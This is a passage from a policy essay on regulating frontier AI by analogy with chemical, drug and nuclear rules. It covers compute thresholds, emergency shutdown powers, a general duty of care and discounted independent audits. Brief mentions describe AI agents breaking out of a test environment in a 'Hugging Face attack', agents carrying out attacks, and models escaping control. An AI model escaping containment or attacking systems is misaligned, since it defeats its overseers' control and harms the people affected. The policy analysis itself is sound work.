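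Recent American proposals mostly rely on emergency powers instead. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A developer could therefore release its model unless the government had strong evidence against it, whereas a drug company can't sell a product without evidence to support it.

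Some proposals go further. The experts advising California would let state officials order an immediate shutdown, which a developer could challenge in court afterward. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, considers Anthropic's bill reasonable but weaker than the competing FRONTIER Act. A shutdown power is useful for a model that a company runs on its own computers, but it does little about one that people have already downloaded. Approval before release is the stronger protection for downloadable models.

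### A general duty below the threshold

A general duty could cover efficient models that fall below any compute threshold. If it followed OSHA's version, the regulator would have to prove, among other things, that the industry recognized the hazard and that a feasible remedy existed.

The Hugging Face attack shows how this might work. Before July 2026, a small developer might have argued that its industry didn't recognize the danger of agents breaking out of a test. That argument would be much harder to make now. OpenAI has also described remedies, such as isolating the network and monitoring the agents. A 12-person company that ran a powerful agent without any of these remedies could be in breach, whatever its compute or revenue.

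As with chemicals, the duty would be less effective against a new danger or a company the regulator had never heard of, so it would work best alongside a threshold.

Negligence law already serves part of this purpose. For example, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over attacks by its agents (CalMatters). Amodei wants companies to remain liable even if they follow new safety rules (InfoCom). But a start-up with few assets can't pay for the damage from a disaster, so lawsuits alone would leave the gap Shavell found for other small firms.

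### Fee relief and paid audits

Helping small developers pay for safety work is the easiest part to transfer, because it doesn't require anyone to measure danger. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP on A100 chips that run at 40 percent of their top speed and cost $1.50 an hour to rent. The run would take about 22 million chip-hours:

22 million × $1.50 = $33 million

If an independent audit cost $2 million, it would add 6 percent to this bill. A 75 percent discount, like the FDA's for medical devices, would reduce that to 1.5 percent. For a run ten times as large on the same terms, the undiscounted audit would add 0.6 percent. These prices are assumptions, but much of an audit's cost is fixed, especially if it takes many hours of experts' time, so the burden is likely to be heaviest for small developers.

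The discount needs a source of funding. One of California's November proposals would add a surcharge to audit fees to fund public computing for AI research (CalMatters). The surcharge would make audits more expensive for small developers unless they were exempt. Public money or a levy on the largest companies would be a better source.

An evaluator's pay shouldn't influence its findings. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the amount didn't depend on the outcome (CNA). That rule alone is fairly weak, because an evaluator may still treat a company leniently to win next year's contract. If a state agency chose the evaluator and paid it from a common fund, a small developer could get a discount without hiring the most lenient evaluator.

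### How well anyone can measure the hazard

Chemical regulators knew much more about the hazard they were regulating than AI regulators do. When OSHA set its chlorine threshold at 1,500 pounds, scientists already knew roughly what concentration harms people, and engineers could model how a cloud would spread. OSHA could therefore explain what its threshold meant in a way that nobody can for 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler acknowledge great uncertainty about how dangerous models are at any given level of compute, so a threshold could easily be too low or too high.

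There is also no record of AI disasters to learn from. According to Baker Botts, none of the incidents that leading developers had recently disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A skeptic can reasonably say that the law would impose costs to prevent still-theoretical harms. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because that evidence might come from a catastrophe.

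Even with good measurements, chemical regulators did not get precise answers. OSHA's and EPA's thresholds for methyl isocyanate differ by a factor of 40, compared with a factor of 10 between California's and the EU's compute thresholds. Unlike the compute thresholds, however, the chemical thresholds rest on assumptions that anyone can examine and dispute.

Chemical lists also worked worst where the hazard was hardest to measure, as with the reactive chemicals that the Chemical Safety Board studied. An AI model is more like those chemicals than like chlorine, because its danger depends on who uses it, what tools it has and how much computing power the user can afford.

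The lack of good measurements is therefore a stronger argument against using a compute threshold to decide which safeguards a developer needs than against duties triggered by an activity or by possession. For example, federal regulators decided in 1956 that almost every reactor needed a license, nearly 20 years before the first full study of how likely reactor accidents were. But strict rules adopted under uncertainty can be hard to relax later. The NRC didn't propose its lighter rules for microreactors until 2026.
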